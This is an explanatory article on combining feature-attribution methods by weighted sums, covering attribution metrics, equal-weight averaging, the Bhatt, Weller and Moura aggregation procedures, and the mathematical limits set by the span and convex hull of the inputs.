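# Combining feature-attribution methods by weighted sums: how it works, what it improves, and the limit set by the span of the inputs

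## Feature attributions and how they are scored

A feature attribution is a vector of scores that measure how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to a single prediction. Data scientists use attributions to examine models that are too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods applied to the same prediction often return quite different scores. One response is to combine the attributions from several methods into one by a weighted sum. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) set out a framework for doing so, and *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) showed how to compute the best weights for each prediction.

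A bank's model might turn three facts about a loan applicant (income, existing debt and years in the current job) into an approval score. Suppose one applicant scores 0.7 and an average applicant would score 0.3. An attribution method might return the vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), meaning that income raised the score by 0.6, debt lowered it by 0.3, and time in the job raised it by 0.1. These numbers sum to 0.4, the gap between the two scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this property completeness in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and only some methods have it. If the input is an image, the features are usually pixels and the vector can be shown as a heatmap. In general, a model f takes an input x with d features, and the attribution φ(x) is a vector of d real numbers.

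### How the main methods obtain their scores

Gradient methods start from the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature. Saliency uses the size of that derivative at the input, and Input×Gradient multiplies the derivative by the feature's value. Gradients of deep networks tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the input with small random noise added.

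Integrated Gradients, the best-known path method, needs a baseline input x′ to stand for "nothing there", such as a black image. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

φⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so the method has completeness, but they all depend on the choice of baseline.

Activation-map methods explain an image network's output using its internal activations. GradCAM sums the activations of the last convolutional layer, with weights derived from the gradients (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022, *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*). Because that layer represents coarse regions rather than single pixels, the resulting heatmap is blurry.

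Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of f near x and uses its coefficients as scores. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, with features as the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature j is its average contribution over all sets it could join:

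φⱼ = (1/d) · Σ_S [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

Here S runs over all sets of the other features, and C(d−1, |S|) counts the sets of the same size as S. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP estimate the values from a sample of them. The formula also doesn't specify what the model receives in place of an absent feature, so someone has to choose.

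### How far the methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey argue that choices of this kind (the baseline, the path, what "absent" means, which neighbourhood counts as near) produce many of the disagreements. A toy model in *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Let f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and x₁ averages zero. A method that considers x₁ alone and averages over everything else gives it a contribution of 0, because the positive and negative effects cancel. A method that measures what is lost when x₁ is removed and everything else stays gives 3x₁x₂. Shapley values split the shared term equally between the two features, so x₁ gets 1.5x₁x₂. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, these contributions are 0, 1.5 and 0.75, while saliency gives 3. None of these four values is a computational error. Correlated features can also cause disagreement, even where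 nothing interacts. In the same model, x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high, and some methods credit x₄ with part of the effect of x₃.

The standard measurements on real data come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They ran six methods on four datasets and compared every pair of methods, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features and labels each as low or high risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on text. For a news classifier, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the eleven top-scoring words in the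 same position. On images, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

Some pairs of methods agree more than others, though. LIME and KernelSHAP reached a rank correlation of about 0.90 on images, where both scored a small number of large segments. Both also fit weighted linear models, which may explain part of the agreement. On the tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, but much weaker agreement across those two groups. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar split in models of brain scans. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient correlated at 0.96 or higher in every configuration, while plain saliency correlated with Integrated Gradients at −0.35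 in one of them. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient both scale gradients by the input, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which deals with flood detection from radar images, notes that different parameter settings of a single method can also give different attributions for the same prediction.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial where a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also showed 25 participants (about half of them from the interviews) pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that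 included it, and Input×Gradient in 7.0% of those that included it. They often gave weak reasons, such as the method's theory or publication date, or a match with their own intuition.

### Measuring the quality of an attribution

Nobody has a ground truth for what a large network relied on, so researchers score attributions by properties they can compute. The metrics below measure robustness, faithfulness and simplicity.

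Average sensitivity measures how much an attribution moves when the input moves slightly:

SENS_avg = E_ε ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖

where ε is small random noise, E_ε is the average over it and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Maximum sensitivity replaces the average by the worst case over all perturbations up to some size δ:

SENS_max = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x + ε)‖

Lower scores mean greater robustness on both measures. Researchers estimate the maximum from a finite sample of perturbations, so the figure they report can be below the true maximum but not above it. Bhatt and colleagues compare x with nearby data points that receive the same prediction, whereas Decker and colleagues add artificial noise to x. Decker and colleagues also square the distance in their experiments, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. Low sensitivity is also easy to get by cheating, since a method that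 returns the same vector for every input scores a perfect zero.

Infidelity, which Decker and colleagues take from earlier work by Yeh and others, tests an attribution as a predictor. Subtract a random perturbation I from the input, use the scores to predict how far the output will fall, and compare this with the actual fall:

INFD = E_I [ (Iᵀφ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

The term Iᵀφ(x) multiplies each feature's perturbation by its score and adds up the results. A lower value of the overall measure means a more faithful attribution. In their experiments, Decker and colleagues replace a random fifth of the image with a blurred copy. They set I to a mask of zeros and ones that marks this area, so Iᵀφ(x) is the sum of the scores in it. Using a mask changes which attribution gets the best result. For a linear model f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ, the general formula gives a perfect zero to the plain gradient,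 φ = w. The masked version gives zero to φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ), where b is the replacement input. Integrated Gradients returns this attribution when b is its baseline.

Faithfulness correlation uses the same two quantities but correlates them instead of subtracting them:

FCOR = corr_I ( Iᵀφ(x), f(x) − f(x − I) )

Higher scores are better. Bhatt and colleagues compute the metric by setting random, equal-sized groups of features to a baseline value. Researchers dispute whether either metric captures what a model relies on, and *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* adds that faithfulness metrics also show inconsistencies.

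For simplicity, Bhatt and colleagues define complexity as an entropy. Take absolute values, scale them to sum to one, and compute

C = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ, with pⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σₗ |φₗ|

Complexity is 0 when one feature carries the whole explanation and ln d when all d features count equally.

In the loan example, suppose we replace the applicant's features one at a time with the average applicant's values, and the approval score falls by 0.5 without the income, rises by 0.3 without the debt and falls by 0.2 without the job history. Counting a rise as a negative decrease, the attribution (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) predicted decreases of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, and the actual decreases were 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The errors are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, so infidelity over these three perturbations is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.007. The faithfulness correlation is 0.98. Complexity is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈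 0.90, not far below the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

### Putting attributions on a common scale

Raw scores from different methods do not share a unit. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them considered the scores not directly comparable. In Mahlau and Nolde's set of image methods, RISE (which hides parts of the image at random) gives differences in probability between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad gives mostly tiny numbers around zero, and PolyCAM, an extension of GradCAM, gives products of activations with no upper limit. They show that the unnormalised average looks like PolyCAM, because the other methods contribute very little to it.

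So some normalisation has to come first, and every kind has a drawback. Dividing each vector by its length, or by the sum of its absolute scores, keeps the signs and the proportions. Mapping the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 loses both. The loan vector becomes (1, 0, 0.44), so debt, the only feature that counted against the applicant, appears to have had no influence. Subtracting the mean can also flip signs, as Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) warn in *NormEnsembleXAI*. The loan vector has a mean of 0.13, so the score for time in the job changes from 0.1 to −0.03.

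Decker and colleagues define their method for scores between 0 and 1. A simple way to convert signed scores to that range is to take their absolute values and divide each by the largest. This affects the metrics in the loan example as follows.

| Scores | Infidelity | Faithfulness correlation | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Divided by the maximum: (1, −0.5, 0.17) | 0.097 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
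| Absolute values: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.127 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Absolute values, divided by the maximum: (1, 0.5, 0.17) | 0.297 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Taking absolute values removes the sign of each score. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an image classifier, large positive scores mark pixels that favour the predicted class and large negative scores mark pixels that favour the opposite. Without the sign, both look equally "important". Dividing by the maximum removes the scale, so the scores no longer sum to the change in the output. An applicant whose features moved the output by a few thousandths can then get the same vector as one whose features moved it by half. Neither step changes the complexity, because its formula already ignores sign and scale.

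### Weighted sums, span and convex hull

Call the attributions that go in the base attributions, φ¹ to φᵏ, one from each of k methods. A weighted sum, or linear combination, is

ω₁φ¹ + ω₂φ² + … + ωₖφᵏ

with a single number ωᵢ for each method, which multiplies all of that method's scores alike. The result is the combined attribution. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to one, the weighted sum is a convex combination; the plain average, with every weight equal to 1/k, is the simplest case.

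The two base attributions for the loan applicant, φ¹ = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and φ² = (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), can be drawn as arrows from the origin in three-dimensional space. Their convex combinations fill the straight segment between the arrow tips, which is their convex hull. The average, (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), is the midpoint of that segment. With arbitrary weights, including negative ones, the combinations fill the plane that contains both arrows, which is their span. Weights of 2 and −1 give (1.0, −0.1, −0.1), which is in the span but well outside the hull. (If the two arrows lay along the same line, the span would be just that line.) Multiplying φ¹ by ten moves its tip and therefore changes the hull, but the plane stays the same. The vector of actual changes from the worked example, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), lies slightly off the plane, so no choice of weights produces it.

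## Averaging several attributions with equal weights

The simplest weighted sum gives every method the same weight. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, proposed it for image classifiers. They scale each heatmap so that its scores sum to one, and then take the mean at every pixel:

φ̄ = (1/k) · (φ¹ + φ² + … + φᵏ)

Equal weights reflect the assumption that all the methods are equally good estimators of some true explanation. One variant divides the mean at each pixel by the disagreement there, so it is no longer a weighted sum. Some single methods, such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, already average gradients internally.

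### Finding the important features

Rieger and Hansen tested the mean on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The base attributions came from saliency, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They kept only the positive scores. To test a heatmap, they cut the image into about 300 segments, replaced them with uninformative filler in order from highest score to lowest, and recorded how quickly the network's output fell. A higher number in the table means the output fell sooner, so the segments with the highest scores mattered more to the network.

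| Network | Average score of the five methods | Best single method | Mean attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (GradCAM) | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (GradCAM) | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (Guided Backpropagation) | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (GradCAM) | 86.6 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 |

The mean beat the best single method on four networks, though by a large margin only on ResNet101, and tied with it on ResNet50. The best single method differed between networks, so for someone who doesn't know which one to pick, the single methods' average score is a more relevant comparison. The mean beat that average by 3 to 4 points on every network.

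The advantage was smaller on easier data. For networks trained on small greyscale images, Rieger and Hansen removed random sets of pixels and correlated the fall in output with their summed scores, much as faithfulness correlation does. The mean scored higher than the single methods on pictures of clothing, but Guided Backpropagation did about as well on handwritten digits. They suspect that simple tasks leave less uncertainty for averaging to remove.

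Rieger and Hansen also compared heatmaps with the regions people had marked as important in 90 photographs. On three networks, the mean of all five methods had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.66 with the human annotations. The best single method had 0.60 to 0.65, and the difference was within the margin of error. The mean of just SmoothGrad and GradCAM reached 0.65 to 0.70. That comparison is biased in their favour because they were chosen for scoring best on the same test, and the regions people mark may not be the ones the network uses. Still, the result suggests that including weak methods at equal weight makes the average worse. Decker and colleagues later optimised the weights instead, using the plain mean as a baseline.

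### Resistance to manipulation

Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can change an input image imperceptibly so that the heatmap changes but the prediction doesn't. Rieger and Hansen assumed an attacker who knows the network and its weights, can alter only the image, and wants to make its heatmap look like that of another image. They averaged saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. They left Integrated Gradients out of the average because it takes thirty times as much computation, but attacked it separately for comparison.

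In the easier scenario, the attacker targets one method and the user looks at a heatmap from another. Images built to fool Guided Backpropagation had much less effect on LRP. In the harder scenario, the attacker knows which methods go into the mean and optimises against it. The table gives averages over 100 images for a VGG16 network. The first two columns of numbers measure how much closer the attack brought the heatmap to the target, so lower is better for the defender.

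| Attribution under attack | Rise in correlation with target | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Change to the image (mean squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Mean of saliency, Guided Backpropagation and LRP | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The mean was harder to manipulate, though a 0.54 rise in correlation is still large. The mean was barely better than saliency when measured by the squared distance between heatmaps.

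Rieger and Hansen read the small change to the image in the last column as further support for their defence. But it could also mean that the attack on the mean didn't go as far as the others, especially since they chose its step size and number of steps separately. Attacking every method with the same limit on image change would settle this.

They also tried to blank out a square in the middle of the heatmap. The mean kept 31% of its original scores there, and the best single method kept 21%. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) report 14% and 6% for the same kind of test. The mean does best in both papers, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

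Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list averaging among the known defences and say it works because the attacker targeted only one method. This doesn't explain the harder case, where the attacker targets the mean itself. Rieger and Hansen conjecture that averaging diverse methods smooths out the sharp local changes in the gradient that attackers exploit. The defence should be weaker against attacks that move all the heatmaps together. Rieger and Hansen cite earlier work in which attackers who could modify the network's weights fooled every method under study, and *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that altered images shifted several methods' heatmaps at once for a model that matches images with text.

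### Why the mean beats the average member

Suppose that a true attribution φ* exists. Rieger and Hansen show that

(1/k) Σᵢ ‖φⁱ − φ*‖² = ‖φ̄ − φ*‖² + (1/k) Σᵢ ‖φⁱ − φ̄‖²

The left side is the average squared error of the base attributions, and the right side is the squared error of their mean plus their spread around it. The spread is never negative, so the mean's squared error is at most the average squared error of the base attributions. The difference is larger when the base attributions disagree more.

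For the loan applicant, we use the actual changes in the approval score, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), as the ground truth. The base attributions (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) have squared errors of 0.02 and 0.14, which average 0.08. Their mean, (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), has a squared error of 0.02. The remaining 0.06 is the spread of the two attributions around their mean. The mean's error is three quarters lower than the average error, but the same as the first attribution's.

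The same identity holds with any vector g in place of φ*. The spread doesn't depend on g, so the total squared distance from g to the base attributions is smallest when g = φ̄, which Bhatt and colleagues state as a standard result. The mean is therefore a good compromise between the methods, but it can be far from the truth if all the methods are.

Bhatt and colleagues also bound the error itself, without squaring:

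‖φ̄ − φ*‖ ≤ (1/k) Σᵢ ‖φⁱ − φ*‖

The proof uses the fact that the error vector of the mean is the average of the members' error vectors. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most the average of their lengths. From this they conclude that by aggregating "we do better than when using one explanation function alone". This doesn't follow, because the bound only shows that the mean does at least as well as the members do on average, and the best member may still have a smaller error than the mean.

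If two attributions have errors of lengths 1 and 3 that point in the same direction, their mean has an error of 2, which equals the bound and is twice the error of the better attribution. If the errors are at right angles, the mean's error is about 1.58. If they point in opposite directions, which is the most favourable case, it is 1, the same as the better attribution's error. In general, the mean of two attributions can beat the better one only if the worse one's error is less than three times as large and the two errors point in sufficiently different directions.

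In practice the mean sometimes performs worse than the best single method, as Xu and colleagues found. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for robustness, which they measured as how well the ranking of features held up under small changes to the input. They averaged attributions from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. On all five of their datasets, the mean scored between the least and most robust of the three attributions. On the white wine data, it scored 0.67, while the neural network's attribution alone scored 0.93.

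### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Whether averaging helps depends on what the errors have in common. Write each base attribution as φⁱ = φ* + b + eⁱ, where b is an error that all the methods share and eⁱ is the rest of method i's error. Averaging leaves b untouched. If the individual errors average zero, have the same expected squared length σ² and are uncorrelated, then

expected squared error of the mean = ‖b‖² + σ²/k

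With ten methods, the second term falls to a tenth of σ² and the first does not change. If the methods' errors are correlated, the second term falls less. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, ten methods reduce it only to 0.55σ², and no number of methods reduces it below 0.5σ². Xu and colleagues point out that attributions for a single model are never fully independent, since they all come from that model.

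*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives an example of errors that do cancel. When several features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run may produce one that relies mainly on the second. If the models rely on each feature in the group equally often, averaging the attributions over many independently trained models gives all the features equal credit. Averaging more methods on one trained model wouldn't remove that model's reliance on a particular feature.

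Attribution methods can share an error, as an experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) in *Feature salience* shows. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the data, in which a translucent watermark appeared mostly on dogs, equally often on both, or not at all. In all three cases, all five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark in test images. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. This is an error if we want an attribution to show what a network has learned, and averaging can't remove it. Clark and colleagues use absolute scores, so if the heatmaps are scaled to the same total, the watermark's share of the mean heatmap is the average of its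 shares in the five heatmaps.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, also find this for scores that rate a feature's importance across a whole dataset. Averaging the scores from several trained models reduces their variance but keeps the bias that comes from each model's prediction error. They get more accurate scores by averaging the models' predictions and then explaining the combined model.

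### What the mean can hide

The choice of normalisation can determine which feature ranks first. The attributions (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.35, 0.6, 0.05) each sum to one, and their mean, (0.375, 0.4, 0.225), ranks the second feature first. Dividing each attribution by its largest score before averaging gives (0.79, 0.75, 0.54), which ranks the first feature first. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) raises this problem for a credit-risk model, where LIME's top feature ranked only eleventh under Shapley values. It argues that averaging two rankings that disagree gives an artefact of the normalisation, and that it is safer to report which features both methods select.

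Averaging signed scores can also hide a feature's influence. Vascotto and colleagues note that if three attributions give a feature the scores ν, ν and −2ν, the mean is zero, even though all three treat the feature as influential. The past bankruptcy on which two explanations of a loan denial disagreed could get a mean score of zero in the same way. Vascotto and colleagues generally welcome the way a mean penalises conflicting signs, because it keeps a feature from getting a large score on disputed evidence, but they list cancellation to zero as a case that a better rule should handle.

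Taking absolute values before averaging would give 4ν/3, which keeps the feature visible but loses its direction. Rieger and Hansen avoided the problem on ImageNet by dropping negative scores, which also drops any evidence against the predicted class. A simpler precaution is to report the standard deviation next to the mean. It is about 1.4ν for the scores ν, ν and −2ν, but close to zero for a feature that all three methods score near zero.

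## How Bhatt, Weller and Moura combine explanations

The plain mean gives every method the same weight, whatever the user needs from the explanation. Bhatt and colleagues instead start with a criterion that reflects that need, such as average sensitivity or complexity. Given a trained model and a set of base attributions, they look for a combination that does at least as well on the criterion as every base attribution. This goal is stricter than the bound for the mean, which only compares the mean with the members' average. The combination can be a weighted sum, though they also consider the median and votes over rankings.

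Bhatt, Weller and Moura define criteria for robustness, faithfulness and simplicity, but build combinations only for robustness and simplicity. They write that faithfulness is "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate".

### Different methods win on different criteria

Bhatt and colleagues scored six single methods on neural networks trained on three datasets. Adult contains census records, from which the network predicts whether a person has a high income. Iris contains measurements of 150 flowers, and MIMIC contains intensive-care records from which the network predicts sepsis. The six methods were KernelSHAP, three gradient methods, Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values by random sampling, and DeepLIFT, which compares the output with that for a reference input and passes the difference back through the layers. For each dataset, the table shows the most stable method and compares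 its faithfulness with the highest faithfulness among the six. These faithfulness scores were obtained by replacing the removed features with average values.

| Dataset | Most stable method | Its average sensitivity | Its faithfulness correlation | Best faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Integrated Gradients | 0.017 | 0.33 | 0.60 (KernelSHAP) |
| Iris | Saliency | 0.066 | 0.16 | 0.68 (KernelSHAP) |
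| MIMIC | KernelSHAP | 0.005 | 0.36 | 0.58 (Shapley sampling) |

On Iris and MIMIC, the most stable method was also the least faithful, so choosing a method or a set of weights by sensitivity alone could lead to poor faithfulness. The faithfulness ranking also depends on the baseline. On MIMIC, replacing features with zero instead of the average raises DeepLIFT's faithfulness score from 0.54 to 0.84 and moves it to first place.

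### A bound on the sensitivity of a combination

For two methods with weights ω and 1 − ω, both between 0 and 1, Proposition 1 of the paper is

SENS_avg(ωφ¹ + (1 − ω)φ²) ≤ ω · SENS_avg(φ¹) + (1 − ω) · SENS_avg(φ²)

In words, a convex combination is at most as sensitive as the weighted average of its members. To prove this, take a point z near x and write Δ¹ = φ¹(x) − φ¹(z) and Δ² = φ²(x) − φ²(z) for the changes in the two base attributions. The combined attribution changes by ωΔ¹ + (1 − ω)Δ², and by the triangle inequality

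‖ωΔ¹ + (1 − ω)Δ²‖ ≤ ω‖Δ¹‖ + (1 − ω)‖Δ²‖

This is true for every z, so it is also true on average over the nearby points, which gives the proposition.

Bhatt and colleagues assume that all nearby points count equally, but the proof works for any distribution over them. It also extends to more than two methods and to maximum sensitivity. In their experiments, they divide each change by the distance between x and z, which allows explanations to differ more at more distant points. The bound still holds because the division affects both sides equally.

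The proof needs the same ω at x and at z. Bhatt and colleagues meet this condition by choosing one ω for the whole dataset. If we compute new weights for each prediction, as Decker and colleagues do, the combined attribution can change even where the base attributions stay the same.

### Two claims that go beyond the proposition

Bhatt and colleagues conclude from the proposition that a convex combination is "at most as sensitive as any of the explanation functions taken alone". This isn't true in general, for the same reason that the mean's error can be larger than the best member's. If one attribution changes by (1, 0) between x and z and the other by (3, 0), their equally weighted average changes by (2, 0), twice as much as the more stable attribution.

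The same thing happens with real networks. Decker and colleagues measured the average sensitivity of seven gradient-based methods on the VGG16 image network. The methods averaged 0.81 and their plain mean scored 0.60, in line with the proposition, but Guided Backpropagation alone scored 0.52. The plain mean was less stable than the best single method on four of the five networks tested. On the fifth, MobileNetV2, the plain mean scored 0.59 and the best single method 0.75.

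A very unstable method can make the combination much worse. Vascotto and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of their average for this reason. On their neural networks, DeepLIFT had robustness scores of 79% to 98%, compared with 18% to 56% for LIME and 9% to 36% for SHAP.

The other claim, that the best ω is always 0 or 1, is false. It would mean that combining two methods could never improve stability, because the best combination would be the more stable method alone. Suppose the two methods' attributions change by (1, 0) and (0, 1). With equal weights, the combination changes by (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while each method's own change has length 1.

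The mistake may come from confusing the bound with the sensitivity. As ω goes from 0 to 1, the bound (the right-hand side of the proposition) follows a straight line, so it is lowest at one end. The sensitivity follows a curve on or below that line and can be lowest between the ends.

Bhatt and colleagues are right, though, that choosing ω to minimise average sensitivity makes the combination at least as stable as the better of the two methods, since ω = 0 and ω = 1 are among the options. This is guaranteed only on the data used to choose ω. On new data, the combination could be less stable than the better method.

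For a single nearby point, we can work out exactly when mixing helps. Let Δ¹ be the smaller change. Giving some weight to the second method reduces the change when

cos θ < ‖Δ¹‖ / ‖Δ²‖

where θ is the angle between the two changes. For (1, 0) and (3, 0), the cosine is 1 and the ratio is 1/3, so every mixture is worse than the first method alone. For (1, 0) and (0, 3), the cosine is 0. The best weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the combination changes by (0.9, 0.3), which has length 0.95. So even a method that is three times less stable can help a little if it changes in an unrelated direction. With equal weights, however, the combination would be less stable than the first method alone.

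Rescaling the combined attribution can break the guarantee. Bhatt and colleagues scale each base attribution to length 1 before combining them. Suppose two methods return (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995) at x, and the first score of each changes to −0.1 at z. Each attribution changes by 0.2, and so does their mean, which goes from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0). If we rescale the mean to length 1, it goes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), a change of 2. Rescaling multiplies the change by 10 because the second scores cancel out, leaving a mean of length only 0.1.

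Researchers still use convex combinations for stability. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) combine methods such as SHAP and LIME to test whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different demographic groups. They cite Bhatt and colleagues as evidence that combining explanations can improve consistency and reduce vulnerability to attacks. But Bhatt and colleagues didn't test attacks or measure the sensitivity of a combination of methods. Rieger and Hansen's experiments are better evidence about attacks.

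### Two procedures for lowering complexity

Averaging can make an explanation more complex. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which each use only one feature and so have a complexity of 0. Their mean, (−0.5, 0.5), uses both features equally and has the highest possible complexity for two features, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose two procedures for finding an attribution that moves towards the mean but is no more complex than any of the base attributions.

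One is a coordinate-wise walk, similar to gradient descent. It starts at a base attribution and moves individual scores in small steps towards their values in the mean. It takes a step only if the complexity falls, and stops when no step lowers the complexity or when it reaches the mean. Another walk goes the opposite way, from the mean towards the base attribution. After doing this for every base attribution, the procedure returns the simplest endpoint. Since one walk starts at each base attribution and complexity never rises along the way, the result is at most as complex as the simplest base attribution. (Anyone implementing this should note that the pseudocode adds the gradient of the complexity at each step. To lower the complexity, the step has to subtract it.)

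Suppose two methods give our loan applicant the scores (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.1, 0.3) for income, debt and time in the job. Both have a complexity of 0.90, and their mean, (0.6, −0.2, 0.2), has 0.95. The walk starts from the first attribution and moves the debt score from −0.3 to −0.2, because this lowers the complexity. It leaves the job score at 0.1, because raising it would increase the complexity. The result is (0.6, −0.2, 0.1), with a complexity of 0.85.

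This vector isn't a weighted sum of the two attributions. To match its income and debt scores, both weights would have to be 0.5, but then the job score would be 0.2. The walk can leave the span because it changes each feature separately. Its result also depends somewhat arbitrarily on where it starts. If it starts from the second attribution, it reaches (0.6, −0.1, 0.2), which is equally simple but ranks time in the job above debt.

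The other procedure, region shrinking, stays within the convex hull of the attributions. For every pair, it finds the point of lowest complexity on the segment between them. It keeps the simplest of these points, repeats the process on them for a fixed number of rounds, and returns the simplest point found. Later rounds connect points from earlier ones, so the search can reach the interior of the hull.

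Both procedures can miss the best solution. The walk can get stuck depending on the order in which it changes the features, and region shrinking can miss a minimum that isn't on any of its segments. Bhatt and colleagues suggest using region shrinking first and then starting walks from the points it finds.

They show results for one 784-pixel image of a handwritten 4 from the MNIST dataset. The last column expresses complexity as a number of pixels. An explanation that spread its scores equally over that many pixels would have the same complexity.

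| Attribution | Complexity | Equivalent number of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method (DeepLIFT) | 3.688 | 40 |
| Convex combination | 3.685 | 40 |
| Coordinate-wise walk | 3.575 | 36 |
| Region shrinking | 3.208 | 25 |

Region shrinking gave the largest reduction, but a result from one image is weak evidence of how well it works in general. Bhatt and colleagues also don't report whether the simpler explanations were still faithful. They point out that the simplest explanation of an image would put all the attribution on a single pixel, and that tabular data may be better suited to this kind of optimisation.

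Entropy is still a common way to measure complexity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it to compare several types of explanation for language models. The types produce different numbers of scores, so the paper compares lists of equal length for each input.

### Why lower complexity requires cancelling signs

If all scores are non-negative, no convex combination is simpler than its simplest member. To see this, scale two attributions so that each sums to one, and call the results p and q. Their combination is r = ωp + (1 − ω)q. The function −t ln t is concave (its second derivative, −1/t, is negative), so for each feature j

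−rⱼ ln rⱼ ≥ ω(−pⱼ ln pⱼ) + (1 − ω)(−qⱼ ln qⱼ)

Adding this up over the features gives

C(r) ≥ ω C(p) + (1 − ω) C(q)

The complexity of the combination is at least the weighted average of the two attributions' complexities, so it can't be lower than the smaller of them. If the original attributions have different totals, scaling them changes the effective weight ω but not this conclusion.

The same argument works for signed scores if the methods agree on the sign of every feature, because the absolute values then combine in the same way. The loan attributions (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) have complexities of 0.90 and 1.03. Their mean has a complexity of 1.05, and no convex combination of the two has a complexity below 0.90.

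A convex combination can be less complex than every explanation it combines only if attributions with opposite signs cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a complexity of ln 2, but their mean, (1, 0), has a complexity of 0.

This also gives an exact way to do the segment search in region shrinking. Between two attributions, complexity can reach its minimum only at one of the ends or at a weight where some feature's score is zero, because between these points all the signs stay fixed and the concavity argument applies. With d features there are at most d such weights (leaving aside features that are zero all along the segment), so we can check them all. Bhatt and colleagues use convex optimisation for this step, which may miss the minimum because complexity is not a convex function of ω.

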